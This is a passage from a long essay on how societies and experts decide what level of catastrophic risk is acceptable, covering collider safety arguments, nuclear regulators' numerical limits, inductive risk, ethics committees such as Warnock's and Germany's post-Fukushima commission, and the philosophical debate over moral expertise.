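Kent also tried to work out what a consistent policy would require. The UK's National Radiological Protection Board wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it fell below 1 in a million per year. Kent assumed that a typical accident would kill about five people. If the limit for killing five people is a 1 in a million chance per year, the corresponding limit for killing 6 billion is about 1 in 10<sup>15</sup>. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowers it to about 1 in 10<sup>22</sup>.

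Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had discussed a much looser standard, under which an artificial extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, which is roughly 1 in a billion per year. Kent could not see why an existing danger should justify adding an avoidable one. An industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year would get little sympathy for pointing out that natural causes kill far more.

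Kent is also a theoretical physicist, and his figures depend on his own moral views, such as the view that future lives count as much as present ones. He acknowledged this and conceded that most people might disagree. He wanted society to agree on limits before anybody proposed a risky experiment, with experts who had no stake in the result taking part in the debate.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

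Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take this as the actual chance, because the report might contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The people at risk want to know P(X), the probability of catastrophe full stop. The two are related by a standard rule of probability:

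P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term is the probability that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway, and the second is the probability that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. Ord and colleagues suppose that a solid-looking argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is still only 1 in 1,000. The second term is then 1 in a million, a thousand times larger than the report's own figure. The table keeps those two assumptions fixed and varies the report's figure.

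| Probability given in the report | Overall probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> | about 1 in 1 million |

Once the report's figure is well below 1 in a million, lowering it further barely changes the overall probability. The last row is realistic. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety of CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), mentioned at a conference probabilities below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> for a black-hole disaster. For the overall probability to be that low, the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, would also have to be below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>, and nobody has reason to be that sure of a long physics argument.

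Flawed arguments are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that had earlier studied whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, expected a 1954 hydrogen bomb test to yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

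The collider arguments also had flaws. The calculation by Dar and colleagues took around 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far higher than the risk the calculation was meant to rule out. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, the cosmologist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom found a more basic flaw in the argument for its safety. Even if planets were often destroyed, any observers would be on one that had survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. After correcting for this, they still found the risk to be low, below 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> per year.

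One objection is that a mistake in the report might mean the danger is smaller than stated, but an estimate close to zero can rise far more than it can fall. Another is that the formula would forbid everything, since we cannot prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also accept that their own argument could be wrong. Even if it had only a 10 percent chance of being right, the 1 in a billion risk would become roughly 1 in 10 million.

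A safety case is stronger when it rests on several independent arguments, because all of them would have to fail for it to fail. The LHC's safety case had three. The first was that any black hole the collider made would evaporate almost at once. If it did not, known physics suggested that it could not shed its electric charge, so if such black holes were dangerous, the charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it long ago. If that was also wrong, a black hole that could consume the Earth quickly would also have consumed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

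Ord and colleagues were impressed by this but did not think it settled the matter. Suppose society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the second term of the formula must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15 percent. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument.

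A physicist could reasonably answer that 0.15 percent is far too high, because a mistake in the case for safety is not in itself a reason to expect a disaster, and most speculative particles turn out not to exist. If the chance of disaster given such a mistake were 1 in a million, the expected toll would be 0.65 deaths, which many people would accept. But nobody can measure this chance, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be. They also chose the limit of 1,000 deaths only as an illustration. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that an estimate of 1 in 10<sup>40</sup> is worthless than for producing a better one.

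Allowing for error also matters much less when the estimate is already high. If a report puts the risk at 10 percent, allowing for error might raise it to 10.001 percent. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) observes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

CERN asked a panel of outside physicists to check the safety report on the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), and they endorsed it. Ord and colleagues wanted a group with expertise beyond theoretical physics to look at the LHC again, but expected CERN to go ahead without one. When two men sued in Hawaii to delay the collider, the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, without ruling on whether the risk was acceptable. CERN began high-energy collisions in March 2010.

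### Asking people, or watching them

The physicists had no method for deciding how much risk was too much. Engineers and regulators began looking for one in the 1960s. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Chauncey Starr, an engineering dean who had previously run a company that built nuclear reactors, proposed to infer the acceptable level of risk from people's behaviour. He assumed that society had reached a roughly satisfactory balance between the risks and benefits of familiar technologies through trial and error. An analyst could therefore measure that balance and apply it to new technologies.

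Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure, and benefit as the money people spent on an activity or earned from it. He compared activities such as skiing, smoking, flying and using electricity, and drew several conclusions:

- People accept risks about 1,000 times greater when they choose them, as skiers do, than when someone else imposes them.
- The acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so that doubling the benefit makes people willing to bear eight times the risk.
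- The death rate from disease seems to serve as a yardstick for judging other risks.

This approach would make moral experts unnecessary, because the public would already have set the limit by the way it lives. But people may put up with a risk because they do not know about it or cannot afford to avoid it. A family living beside a coal-fired power station in 1969 had not necessarily accepted the smoke. Someone also has to decide that the existing balance is good enough to copy, and no one can work that out from data on skiing accidents.

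For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and say how safe each one ought to be. The participants thought most of the current risks were too high, which counts against Starr's assumption that society had got the balance about right. They also saw little relation between how risky the activities were and how beneficial they were. But their views on what the risks should be partly supported Starr, because they would tolerate more risk from more beneficial activities and wanted stricter standards for some kinds of risk, including involuntary ones.

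Slovic and his colleagues later gave the same list to other groups, including specialists in risk assessment. League members and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while the specialists ranked it twentieth. The specialists' rankings followed the number of deaths per year fairly closely. League members and students estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of anything on the list in an average year, but they worried about a disastrous year, in which they expected an enormous number of deaths. They also gave weight to dread and to the novelty of the danger.

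Some of this was a matter of estimation, and the specialists may well have known better how bad a reactor accident could be. But a person who knew everything the specialists knew could still care more about one accident that kills 10,000 people than about 10,000 accidents that kill one each. The surveys are a reasonable way to find out whether people do care more about the single large accident, at least if they draw on a broader sample than one civic organisation, but they can't establish whether people should.

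### The nuclear regulators' numbers

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has five members whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Congress had required it to ensure adequate protection of the public but had not defined "adequate" numerically. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the NRC promised to state its safety philosophy explicitly. It held workshops, published drafts for comment, tested a provisional version and adopted its safety goals in August 1986.

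The main goal was that nobody should bear significant additional risk from a nuclear plant. The NRC turned this into two limits. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Accidents killed about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year at the time, so the first limit was about 1 in 2 million per year.

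Engineers could tell the NRC how many Americans die in accidents and, less precisely, how often reactors are likely to fail, but not whether to choose 0.1 percent over 1 percent or 0.01 percent. The NRC reasoned that such a small addition would give people near a plant no special cause for concern. That seems sensible, but it is a judgment about what should concern people. The NRC also judged the added risk against the risks people already face, as Starr did, so its reasoning is open to Kent's objection about the asteroids.

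Britain's figures came out of a public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell. Frank Layfield, the lawyer who led it, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The HSE did so in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations* (1988), invited comments and revised the document in 1992. It gave these annual risks of death for an individual:

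- **1 in 1,000** was the most that workers in any industry should face. This was about the level in the most dangerous existing jobs.
- **1 in 10,000** was the most that any large industrial plant should impose on a member of the public. This was a tenth of the limit for workers, and close to the average risk of dying on the roads.
- **1 in 100,000** was the benchmark for the public near a new nuclear power station.
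- **1 in 1 million** was broadly acceptable, because people seldom worry about everyday risks of that size.

Between the highest and lowest levels, an operator had to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This duty followed from a 1974 Act of Parliament that required employers to make work as safe as was "reasonably practicable". The HSE said that "tolerable" did not mean "acceptable". People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit and trust that someone is keeping it under control.

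The HSE's staff knew a lot about industrial accidents, but their right to publish limits came from Parliament. They answered to a commission, and ministers appointed its members after consulting employers, trade unions and local authorities. Dowding calls this governance authority, and it did not depend on the staff being better than other people at moral judgment. A legitimate government backed Compton too, but nobody had asked him to set a limit on the risk to the whole world, and the people who would have borne that risk could not find out that he had set a limit.

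Neither regulator was thinking about the end of the world, and their numbers are hard to apply to it. The bound for RHIC was 2 in a billion per year. Since a catastrophe would kill everyone, the same bound applies to each person's risk, and it is 250 times below the NRC's limit of 1 in 2 million. By Kent's standard, which he also derived from a nuclear regulator's rule, the bound is about 2 million times too high, because he scaled the limit down according to the number of people who would die together. Whether to do that is an ethical question that the regulators' figures for individuals do not settle.

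The HSE later addressed large accidents in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), where it suggested that the annual chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at any one site should be less than 1 in 5,000. Taken literally, this would tolerate a 1 in 6,000 annual chance of killing everybody, which the HSE clearly did not intend.

### Inductive risk

So far the estimate has seemed to be the scientists' business and the tolerance somebody else's. The philosopher Richard Rudner denied that the two come apart so neatly. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he argued roughly as follows:

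1. Scientists, as part of their work, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So a scientist has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to get the answer wrong.

Six years before Buck's article, Rudner argued that we should want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required before accepting that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur, and whether they had consciously considered the question.

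Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do. A batch of polio vaccine might be safe enough to give to animals but not to children, so a single decision to accept that it is free of live virus cannot serve both purposes. The revised Brookhaven review was an attempt at something like what Jeffrey recommended, since it gave bounds on the probability of disaster without specifying which would be acceptable.

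Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that to report a probability of 1 in a million, a scientist must first accept that figure, which raises the same problem again. Jeffrey didn't think that having a degree of confidence in something involved accepting a further hypothesis about it. He may be right about an ideal reasoner, but producing an actual risk assessment involves many choices.

Heather Douglas made this point central to her defence of Rudner in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). One of her examples was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists had to decide which slides of rat livers showed tumours. Some slides were ambiguous, and experts came up with different counts from the same slides. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours tends to overstate the danger, and leaving them out tends to understate it. This choice affects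 any probability later calculated from the counts.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller adopted the most dangerous assumption wherever they were uncertain, because a false alarm would have been much less serious than a false reassurance. Their physics calculation therefore included a value judgment, and a good one. In the revised Brookhaven review, the bound on the strangelet risk runs from about 1 in 50 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on how pessimistic the assumptions are. The choice of which figure to quote from that range matters far more than most disagreements about how much risk to tolerate.

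In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence a scientist demands, but not to take the place of evidence. A physicist may ask for stronger proof that a collider is safe because the Earth is at stake, but may not treat their wish to use the collider as evidence that it is safe.

Her argument seems right about practice, but it does not follow that scientists should use their own values. If a government has said it fears missed dangers more than false alarms, its advisers can choose accordingly. They can also publish the whole range and explain what produces each end, as the Brookhaven reviewers eventually did, although this will not reveal choices they never noticed making.

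### What the physicists and regulators knew

All of these cases needed technical experts, because ethicists or a panel of citizens would not have thought of strangelets or worked out how fast hot air radiates energy. The physicists were also good at finding each other's mistakes, though an outsider multiplied the bound by the number of people alive, and a philosopher helped find the problem with relying on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. If the atmosphere could not burn and dangerous strangelets do not exist, the physicists served the public well by showing that there was little or no risk to accept.

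The physicists were much worse at judging how much doubt was acceptable than at estimating risk. Compton's figure has no known derivation, and four distinguished physicists called a 1 in 10,000 bound on the chance of destroying the Earth comfortable. These were not close calls, since the four withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it. People skilled at estimating a risk can evidently fail at even the simpler parts of judging whether to accept it.

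The nuclear regulators judged acceptable risk better than the physicists had. They had experience setting limits and a legal mandate, and they published their reasons, which others could criticize. But they based their view of what people would tolerate on car crashes, dangerous jobs and cancer, none of which kills most of the population.

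## Ethicists in public roles, 1982 to today

Since the 1980s, governments and hospitals have also asked ethicists to help decide what is acceptable. A philosopher chaired the British committee that proposed a numerical limit on embryo research. Consultants now advise on ethics in most large American hospitals, and a German commission with "ethics" in its name judged whether nuclear power was too dangerous to keep using.

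### The Warnock committee and the fourteenth day

In 1978 a British woman gave birth to the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation. The technique produced embryos that nobody intended to implant, and no British law covered what scientists could do with them. In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under Mary Warnock, a moral philosopher at Oxford, and asked it to recommend policies and safeguards that took account of the social, ethical and legal implications. Warnock was the only philosopher among the sixteen members, who included doctors, a lawyer, a theologian, a social worker and an embryologist, Anne McLaren.

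In its 1984 report, the committee considered how it was right to treat a human embryo and avoided the question of when a human life begins. Most members thought that an embryo deserved some protection in law, though less than a child, and that some research should go ahead. They then needed a point in the embryo's development at which research had to stop. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists proposed 17 days after fertilisation, when the nervous system starts to form. The British Medical Association preferred 14 days, and other bodies wanted to tie the limit to the embryo's implantation in the womb.

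The committee chose 14 days. At about 15 days a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, and after that the embryo can no longer split into identical twins, so some people think there is then a definite individual to protect. An embryologist can say when the streak appears, but neither embryology nor moral philosophy settles whether becoming an individual should matter more than fertilisation or the ability to feel pain. A philosopher who cared only about pain could have defended a much later limit. The committee conceded in its report that no single stage of development stood out biologically, but it drew a line anyway because "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety".

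After two years of discussion, the members still did not fully agree. Three opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research. But Warnock later stressed that the limit was practical because anyone can count days, whereas scientists might argue about whether an embryo had reached a particular stage.

Parliament made the final decision. In 1985 MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. After five more years of public argument, they voted 364 to 193 to allow research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made the 14-day limit law.

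The limit barely restricted scientists at first, because until 2016 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for anything like 14 days. Once two teams had come close, pressure to relax the limit grew, and in 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its blanket ban on going further. This history fits Kent's advice to agree on limits before anybody proposes a risky experiment. It is too late to do that for AI, since developers are already building the systems. A limit on the probability of catastrophe, such as 1 in 1,000, would also lack the merit Warnock stressed in the 14-day limit, which is that people can verify compliance by counting.

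### Consultants in hospitals

Russell McIntyre, the philosopher with the beeper, was an early clinical ethics consultant, a role that has since become an occupation. These consultants answer questions from patients, families and hospital staff who are uncertain or in conflict about values. For example, the children of an unconscious patient may disagree about whether she would have wanted doctors to keep treating her.

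Most people who do this work are not philosophers. In a survey of American hospitals published in 2007, Ellen Fox and two colleagues found that about a third of consultants were physicians and nearly another third were nurses. Only 5 percent had completed a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics. The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities has published a list of core competencies since 1998, including moral reasoning, health law and running meetings. Since 2018 it has also offered a certificate to candidates who have a degree and 400 hours of recent experience and pass a multiple-choice exam.

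The Society's guidance limits consultants to working out which options are ethically acceptable and helping the people involved choose among them. *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation* explains that many writers prefer this to telling people what to do because they doubt that anyone has certain knowledge in ethics. These writers also think that claiming better insight fits badly with moral pluralism and with people's right to make their own decisions.

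Watson and Guidry-Grimes, who are clinical ethicists themselves, go further in *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, arguing that some consultants are experts who can give substantive moral advice. One of their colleagues follows Kant, one is a pragmatist, one distrusts general principles, and one refuses to commit to any approach, yet the four agree on what to recommend in the vast majority of cases. Charlotte Gauckler heard something similar from the eight philosophers she interviewed for *Philosophers in research ethics committees*. They had served on German committees that approve medical studies or stem cell research, and almost all said their own ethical theory made no difference to that work.

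This agreement is evidence of competence, but it may mostly be competence in applying rules that others have already settled. Watson and Guidry-Grimes cite as examples the rules that patients capable of deciding may refuse treatment and that a relative who decides for a patient should follow the patient's wishes. Lawyers would agree on these points too, and one of Gauckler's interviewees saw considerable overlap between the philosopher's job and the lawyer's. Nobody has settled comparable rules for decisions that put everyone's life at risk.

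Consultants also have trouble finding out whether their advice was good. Watson and Guidry-Grimes borrow the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between "kind" learning environments, where feedback is quick and accurate, and "wicked" ones, where it is missing or distorted. A surgeon usually learns soon if an operation has gone wrong. An ethics consultant may hear only that the family was grateful or that the patient went home early, and neither shows that the advice was right. Watson and Guidry-Grimes accept that the certificate tests minimal knowledge and cannot replace feedback.

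In most places the patient or family and the doctor still decide about treatment. Texas is an exception. Under a 1999 law, a doctor who thinks life-sustaining treatment is inappropriate can ask the hospital's ethics or medical committee to review the case. If the committee agrees, the hospital may stop the treatment against the family's wishes after a waiting period, which the legislature lengthened from 10 days to 25 in 2023. The committee has this power because the legislature granted it, and its members need no qualification in ethics.

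### Germany after Fukushima

The closest an ethics body has come to ruling on a catastrophic risk to whole populations was in Germany in 2011. The government had recently extended the working lives of the country's 17 reactors by an average of 12 years. In March an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, and within days Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended the extension and had the oldest German reactors shut down for three months. She then asked two bodies to advise on what to do next.

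Merkel had in effect assigned the estimate of nuclear risk to one body and the question of whether to tolerate it to another. The Reactor Safety Commission, a standing panel of technical specialists, examined how well German reactors would withstand floods, power failures and plane crashes. The new Ethics Commission for a Safe Energy Supply considered whether the country should go on accepting the risk, and how it could manage without nuclear power.

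Klaus Töpfer, a former environment minister, and Matthias Kleiner, an engineer who ran Germany's main research funding agency, chaired the ethics commission. Its 17 members included a Catholic cardinal, a Protestant bishop, the head of a chemical company, a trade union leader, several former politicians, and two sociologists known for their work on risk, Ulrich Beck and Ortwin Renn. Weyma Lübbe was the only professional philosopher. The commission met for eight weeks and held a long televised hearing.

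The technical panel found German reactors better protected than Fukushima against floods and loss of power. The ethics commission did not dispute this. Its report said that Fukushima had changed how people perceived the risk, not the risk itself, and it described two ways of judging that risk:

- On the **categorical** view, a nuclear accident could do harm without any clear limit in space or time, so multiplying its probability by its severity is the wrong way to judge it. A society should not accept such a danger, however unlikely.
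- On the **comparative** view, every source of energy carries risks, and a society should weigh the probable harms and benefits of each against the others.

Daniel would probably lean towards the categorical view, and Ruth would certainly take the comparative one. Without choosing between them, the commission argued that both views led to the same advice, because Germany could replace nuclear power with less dangerous sources. It recommended closing all the reactors within about a decade. On 30 June the Bundestag voted for this by 513 to 79. The last three reactors closed in April 2023.

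Finding a policy that people can support for different reasons is useful, and it is roughly what Sidgwick recommended. But the agreement depended on a factual claim about the alternatives to nuclear power. The commission had wanted cleaner sources to replace the reactors. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that coal had filled much of the gap and that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. If the economists are right, Ruth has good reason to think that closing the reactors so soon was a mistake, while Daniel could still defend it.

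It is also hard to say how much the commission's reasoning mattered. Merkel had chosen its members, and she and most voters had already turned against a long future for nuclear power. Parliament might well have ignored a recommendation to keep the reactors.

### Archard's argument from common sense

Philosophers had sat on public bodies for decades when the philosopher David Archard asked, in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts* (2011), whether this meant that they were moral experts. He first rejects four popular reasons for saying no: philosophers disagree so much, nobody can clearly identify the experts, ethics is not objective, and the public does not take experts' advice. The last reason is plainly weak, since many people ignore their doctors' advice about drinking, but the doctors still know more about its effects on the liver. Similarly, moral experts might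 exist even if nobody could identify them, though they would then be useless to the rest of us.

Archard's own reason comes from the way philosophers work. His argument can be set out like this:

1. An expert commands knowledge in some field that other people do not.
2. Modern moral philosophers treat even a developed moral theory as resting, in the end, on common-sense morality, the basic precepts that ordinary people use to run their lives.
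3. Ordinary people already command common-sense morality.
4. So philosophers have no command of moral knowledge that others lack, and they are not moral experts.

The second premise is true of many philosophers, who would drop a theory if it implied that torturing a child for fun was fine. It is not true of others, such as Singer, who thinks that many common moral intuitions deserve little trust. Singer therefore avoids Archard's argument, but people who trust those intuitions have less reason to listen to him.

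The conclusion also follows less easily than it seems to. Almost anyone can understand the axioms of arithmetic, but few people can prove a hard theorem from them. Archard allows for something like this when he says that philosophers may have a limited expertise, since they alone can fully develop a set of moral judgments. How much Archard concedes here depends on whether ethics is like arithmetic. Christopher Cowley, whose view Priaulx and colleagues report, thinks it is not like arithmetic on a question such as euthanasia. In his view, everyone knows the main arguments on each side, and a philosopher who says that one outweighs another is relying on intuition like everybody else.

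Archard has probably shown that philosophers have no private source of moral knowledge, but he has not ruled out that they use the shared source better than other people do. This possibility matters for catastrophic risk because common-sense morality developed to deal with smaller and more familiar dangers. We can use it to judge drunk driving, but it is little help in judging a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. A philosopher therefore has more to add on catastrophic risk than on euthanasia, but other people have fewer firm convictions against which to check the philosopher's conclusions.

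Archard adds that philosophers should not want others to defer to them, even if they have some expertise. For the sake of autonomy and democracy, he wants them to act as advisers and coaches who help people see for themselves why one judgment is better than another. Priaulx and colleagues reply that a coach who can recognise the better judgment already has a kind of expertise, and that Archard's view is therefore much closer to Singer's than it sounds. This seems right, although Archard and Singer would probably still disagree about how often philosophers recognise the better judgment. In *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, Gordon (2014) claims to refute Archard's main argument and says that people should follow philosophers' advice. According to Priaulx and colleagues, however, he admits that he gives no specific argument for following it.

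### Partial and conditional expertise

Bernward Gesang proposed a compromise a year before Archard's article, in *Are Moral Philosophers Moral Experts?* He defines moral experts as people whose moral judgments are very probably correct, and for the right reasons. He argues that whether philosophers qualify depends on how moral judgments are justified. On the coherence theory, a form of which he favours, a judgment is justified if it fits with a person's other beliefs, including their moral theories and intuitions about cases. Philosophers know the theories better than most people, but their intuitions are no better than anyone else's, so Gesang calls them "semi-experts".

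He thinks this is enough to make their judgments better founded than other people's and justify giving them seats on political committees. But a semi-expert cannot tell someone with different intuitions that they are wrong, as a physicist might. Ruth and Daniel's dispute would be especially hard for a semi-expert to settle, because so much of it depends on how bad they find the loss of everyone at once.

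*The Nature and Value of Bioethics Expertise* (2014) argues that bioethicists' moral views are more likely to be correct than other people's, all else being equal, but that this is useful in relatively few cases. Mintz-Woo makes a weaker claim about philosophers in general, that they are well placed to be "weak" moral experts. Weak experts know which moral positions might be correct and what follows from each, while "strong" experts would know which position is correct. He also rejects Singer's emphasis on having time to think, arguing that a real expert should reach the same conclusion faster, as a good chess player does.

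Priaulx and colleagues think that much of this debate rests on the mistaken idea that experts must be a small elite with the right to tell others what to do. They follow the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, who say that people become experts by spending time in a group and absorbing its tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody can fully write down. In this sense, nearly everyone in Britain is an expert in speaking English, although it is a difficult skill. Ordinary moral judgment is similarly widespread. Judging cases on an ethics committee is a more specialised skill, learned by serving on one. A nurse with ten years on a committee may therefore be more expert at this than a newly appointed professor of ethics, though the professor can still explain whether the committee's reasoning is consistent.

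This explains why the Warnock committee and its German counterpart could do useful work with one philosopher each. But long service shows that someone has mastered a committee's way of working, which may itself be bad if, for example, the committee always gave researchers what they wanted. Priaulx and colleagues say that people can be better or worse at moral judgment, but time spent in a group does not show how good someone's judgment is. They also follow Collins and Evans in separating technical questions from political ones, so even a real expert would have no automatic right to decide policy.

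In *Beyond All‐or‐Nothing Approaches to Moral Expertise*, Yarden Niv draws on psychological research into expertise to argue that we should ask when philosophers use their expertise successfully, rather than whether they have it. For instance, they might do well when they have plenty of time and the problem is unfamiliar, but no better than others when they are tired or have a theory to defend. Niv admits that finding these conditions will take more experiments. If philosophers' success depends on such conditions, we have more reason to doubt that good judgment about end-of-life care carries over to extinction risk.

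### What philosophers say about themselves

In the international survey that Bina and colleagues cite, Niv and Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan found that the vast majority of their 4,087 respondents believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training helps people acquire it (*An empirical perspective on moral expertise*, 2022). This suggests that Archard was wrong about the profession as a whole when he thought that most moral philosophers were sceptical of claims that they possess moral expertise.

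According to Bina and colleagues' figures, nearly 90 percent of respondents thought philosophers were better than other people at analysing moral problems, and just under half also credited them with better judgment. Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, however, describe this second group as most of their sample.

Self-assessments like these are weak evidence, partly because philosophers gain status, and sometimes paid work, if other people think they judge well. Philosophers also mostly discuss ethics with each other, so they have few chances to compare themselves with thoughtful outsiders. There is also no agreed track record to check their answers against.

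The pattern of answers adds to the doubt. In 2021 Leiter Reports, a philosophy blog, quoted a finding, apparently from an early version of the same study, that moral philosophers and those who advise public bodies rated philosophers' moral judgment more highly, while analytic philosophers tended to reject the idea that it was superior. The blog called the moral philosophers' assessments "rather self-serving". A more charitable explanation is that people who have sat on committees have seen philosophers improve decisions. The survey does not show which explanation is right, because it recorded what philosophers believe about their judgment but did not test that judgment.

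Sceptical philosophers may be biased too. Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan (2023), in *Liberal-democratic values and philosophers' beliefs about moral expertise*, found that philosophers were more sceptical about moral expertise in societies where the public more strongly supports liberal-democratic values. They suggest that some philosophers deny that moral experts exist because they dislike the idea of experts ruling over everyone else. That would be a bad inference, since a person can know better without having any right to rule. But countries differ in many other ways, including how their universities teach philosophy, so the correlation does not establish the motive.

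## Whether anyone can recognise a moral expert and defer to one: the debate since 2005

Many of the philosophers in Niv and Sulitzeanu-Kenan's survey thought that members of their profession had better moral judgment than other people. Even if they are right, it is unclear how anyone outside the profession could tell. Socrates raises this problem for expertise in general in Plato's *Charmides*, where he argues that only someone who knows medicine can tell a real doctor from an impostor. Patients have since become able to judge doctors by keeping track of who recovers.

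Scott LaBarge returned to Socrates' worry in a 2005 essay on moral expertise, and Michael Cholbi wrote a paper on the credentials problem in 2007. The problem is that the only people who can tell good moral advice from bad are those who don't need it.

### Checking a forecaster and checking an adviser

Sarah McGrath contrasts moral advisers with weather forecasters. Cosker-Rowland (2019) explains in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* that we know forecasters are more reliable than we are because we can compare their past predictions with the weather. McGrath calls this an independent check, meaning a test of reliability that nobody seriously disputes.

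An independent check can settle a question even when highly qualified people disagree. In 1990 the magazine columnist Marilyn vos Savant answered a puzzle about a game show in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping to find a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and lets the contestant switch. Vos Savant said switching improves the contestant's chances, and people with doctorates in mathematics wrote in to say she was wrong. The argument died down only after she and the magazine collected the results of about 1,000 school experiments, which showed she was right.

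No school can test whether medical discoveries justify a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction. Suppose an adviser tells Ruth that they do not, but the developer builds the system anyway and nobody dies. The adviser may still have been right, since even a foolish gamble at those odds ends without extinction 999 times in 1,000.

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, thinks people may exaggerate how hard it is to find someone to trust. We need only an adviser with the experience and good judgment to be right about the question we face, not one who is always right about morality. This is reasonable for everyday problems, where we can watch how our friends treat people over many years. It helps much less with extinction, because nobody has the relevant experience.

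### Looking for a substitute

Without a direct check, an outsider might look for indirect signs of good judgment, such as coherence. If an adviser says in one case that all lives count equally and in another that foreigners count for half, a layperson can see the inconsistency. Experimenters can test for a similar fault by checking whether wording alone changes someone's answers. These tests can reveal a bad adviser but do little to identify a good one, because Ruth, Daniel and a fanatic who thinks that only his own nation matters may all be perfectly consistent.

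The quality of an adviser's arguments is better evidence of moral expertise. But if Ruth can see for herself that an argument is good, she is no longer deferring to the adviser. If she cannot follow it, she may mistake fluency for insight. Mintz-Woo points out that people can give convincing rationales for moral falsehoods as well as for moral truths, and that the true view need not have the more convincing rationale.

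A track record on questions that society has since settled looks more promising, at least for judging past thinkers. Aristotle defended slavery, while Jeremy Bentham argued against punishing sex between men in an essay of about 1785 that was not published in his lifetime. Anyone choosing between them on this basis would pick Bentham, and so few people now defend slavery that the test might even satisfy McGrath. But it cannot separate living advisers, since nearly all of them condemn slavery. To test them, we would have to record their views on questions that are still open, wait a century or so, and trust later generations to judge those views correctly.

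Agreement among experts would be reassuring if they had reached the same answer independently, but it would mean little if they had all learned their ethics from the same few teachers. We would also need to know who the experts were before we could tell whether they agreed.

### The argument from disagreement

McGrath thinks that disagreement also threatens what we take ourselves to know. Suppose you believe that your train leaves at a quarter past the hour, while your friend Alice believes it leaves at half past. If you know that she read an old timetable, you can go on trusting your own belief. But if, as far as you can tell, you are just as likely to be mistaken as she is, you do not know when the train leaves. McGrath's argument about morality runs roughly as follows:

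1. If someone disagrees with you, and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are, you do not know that you are right.
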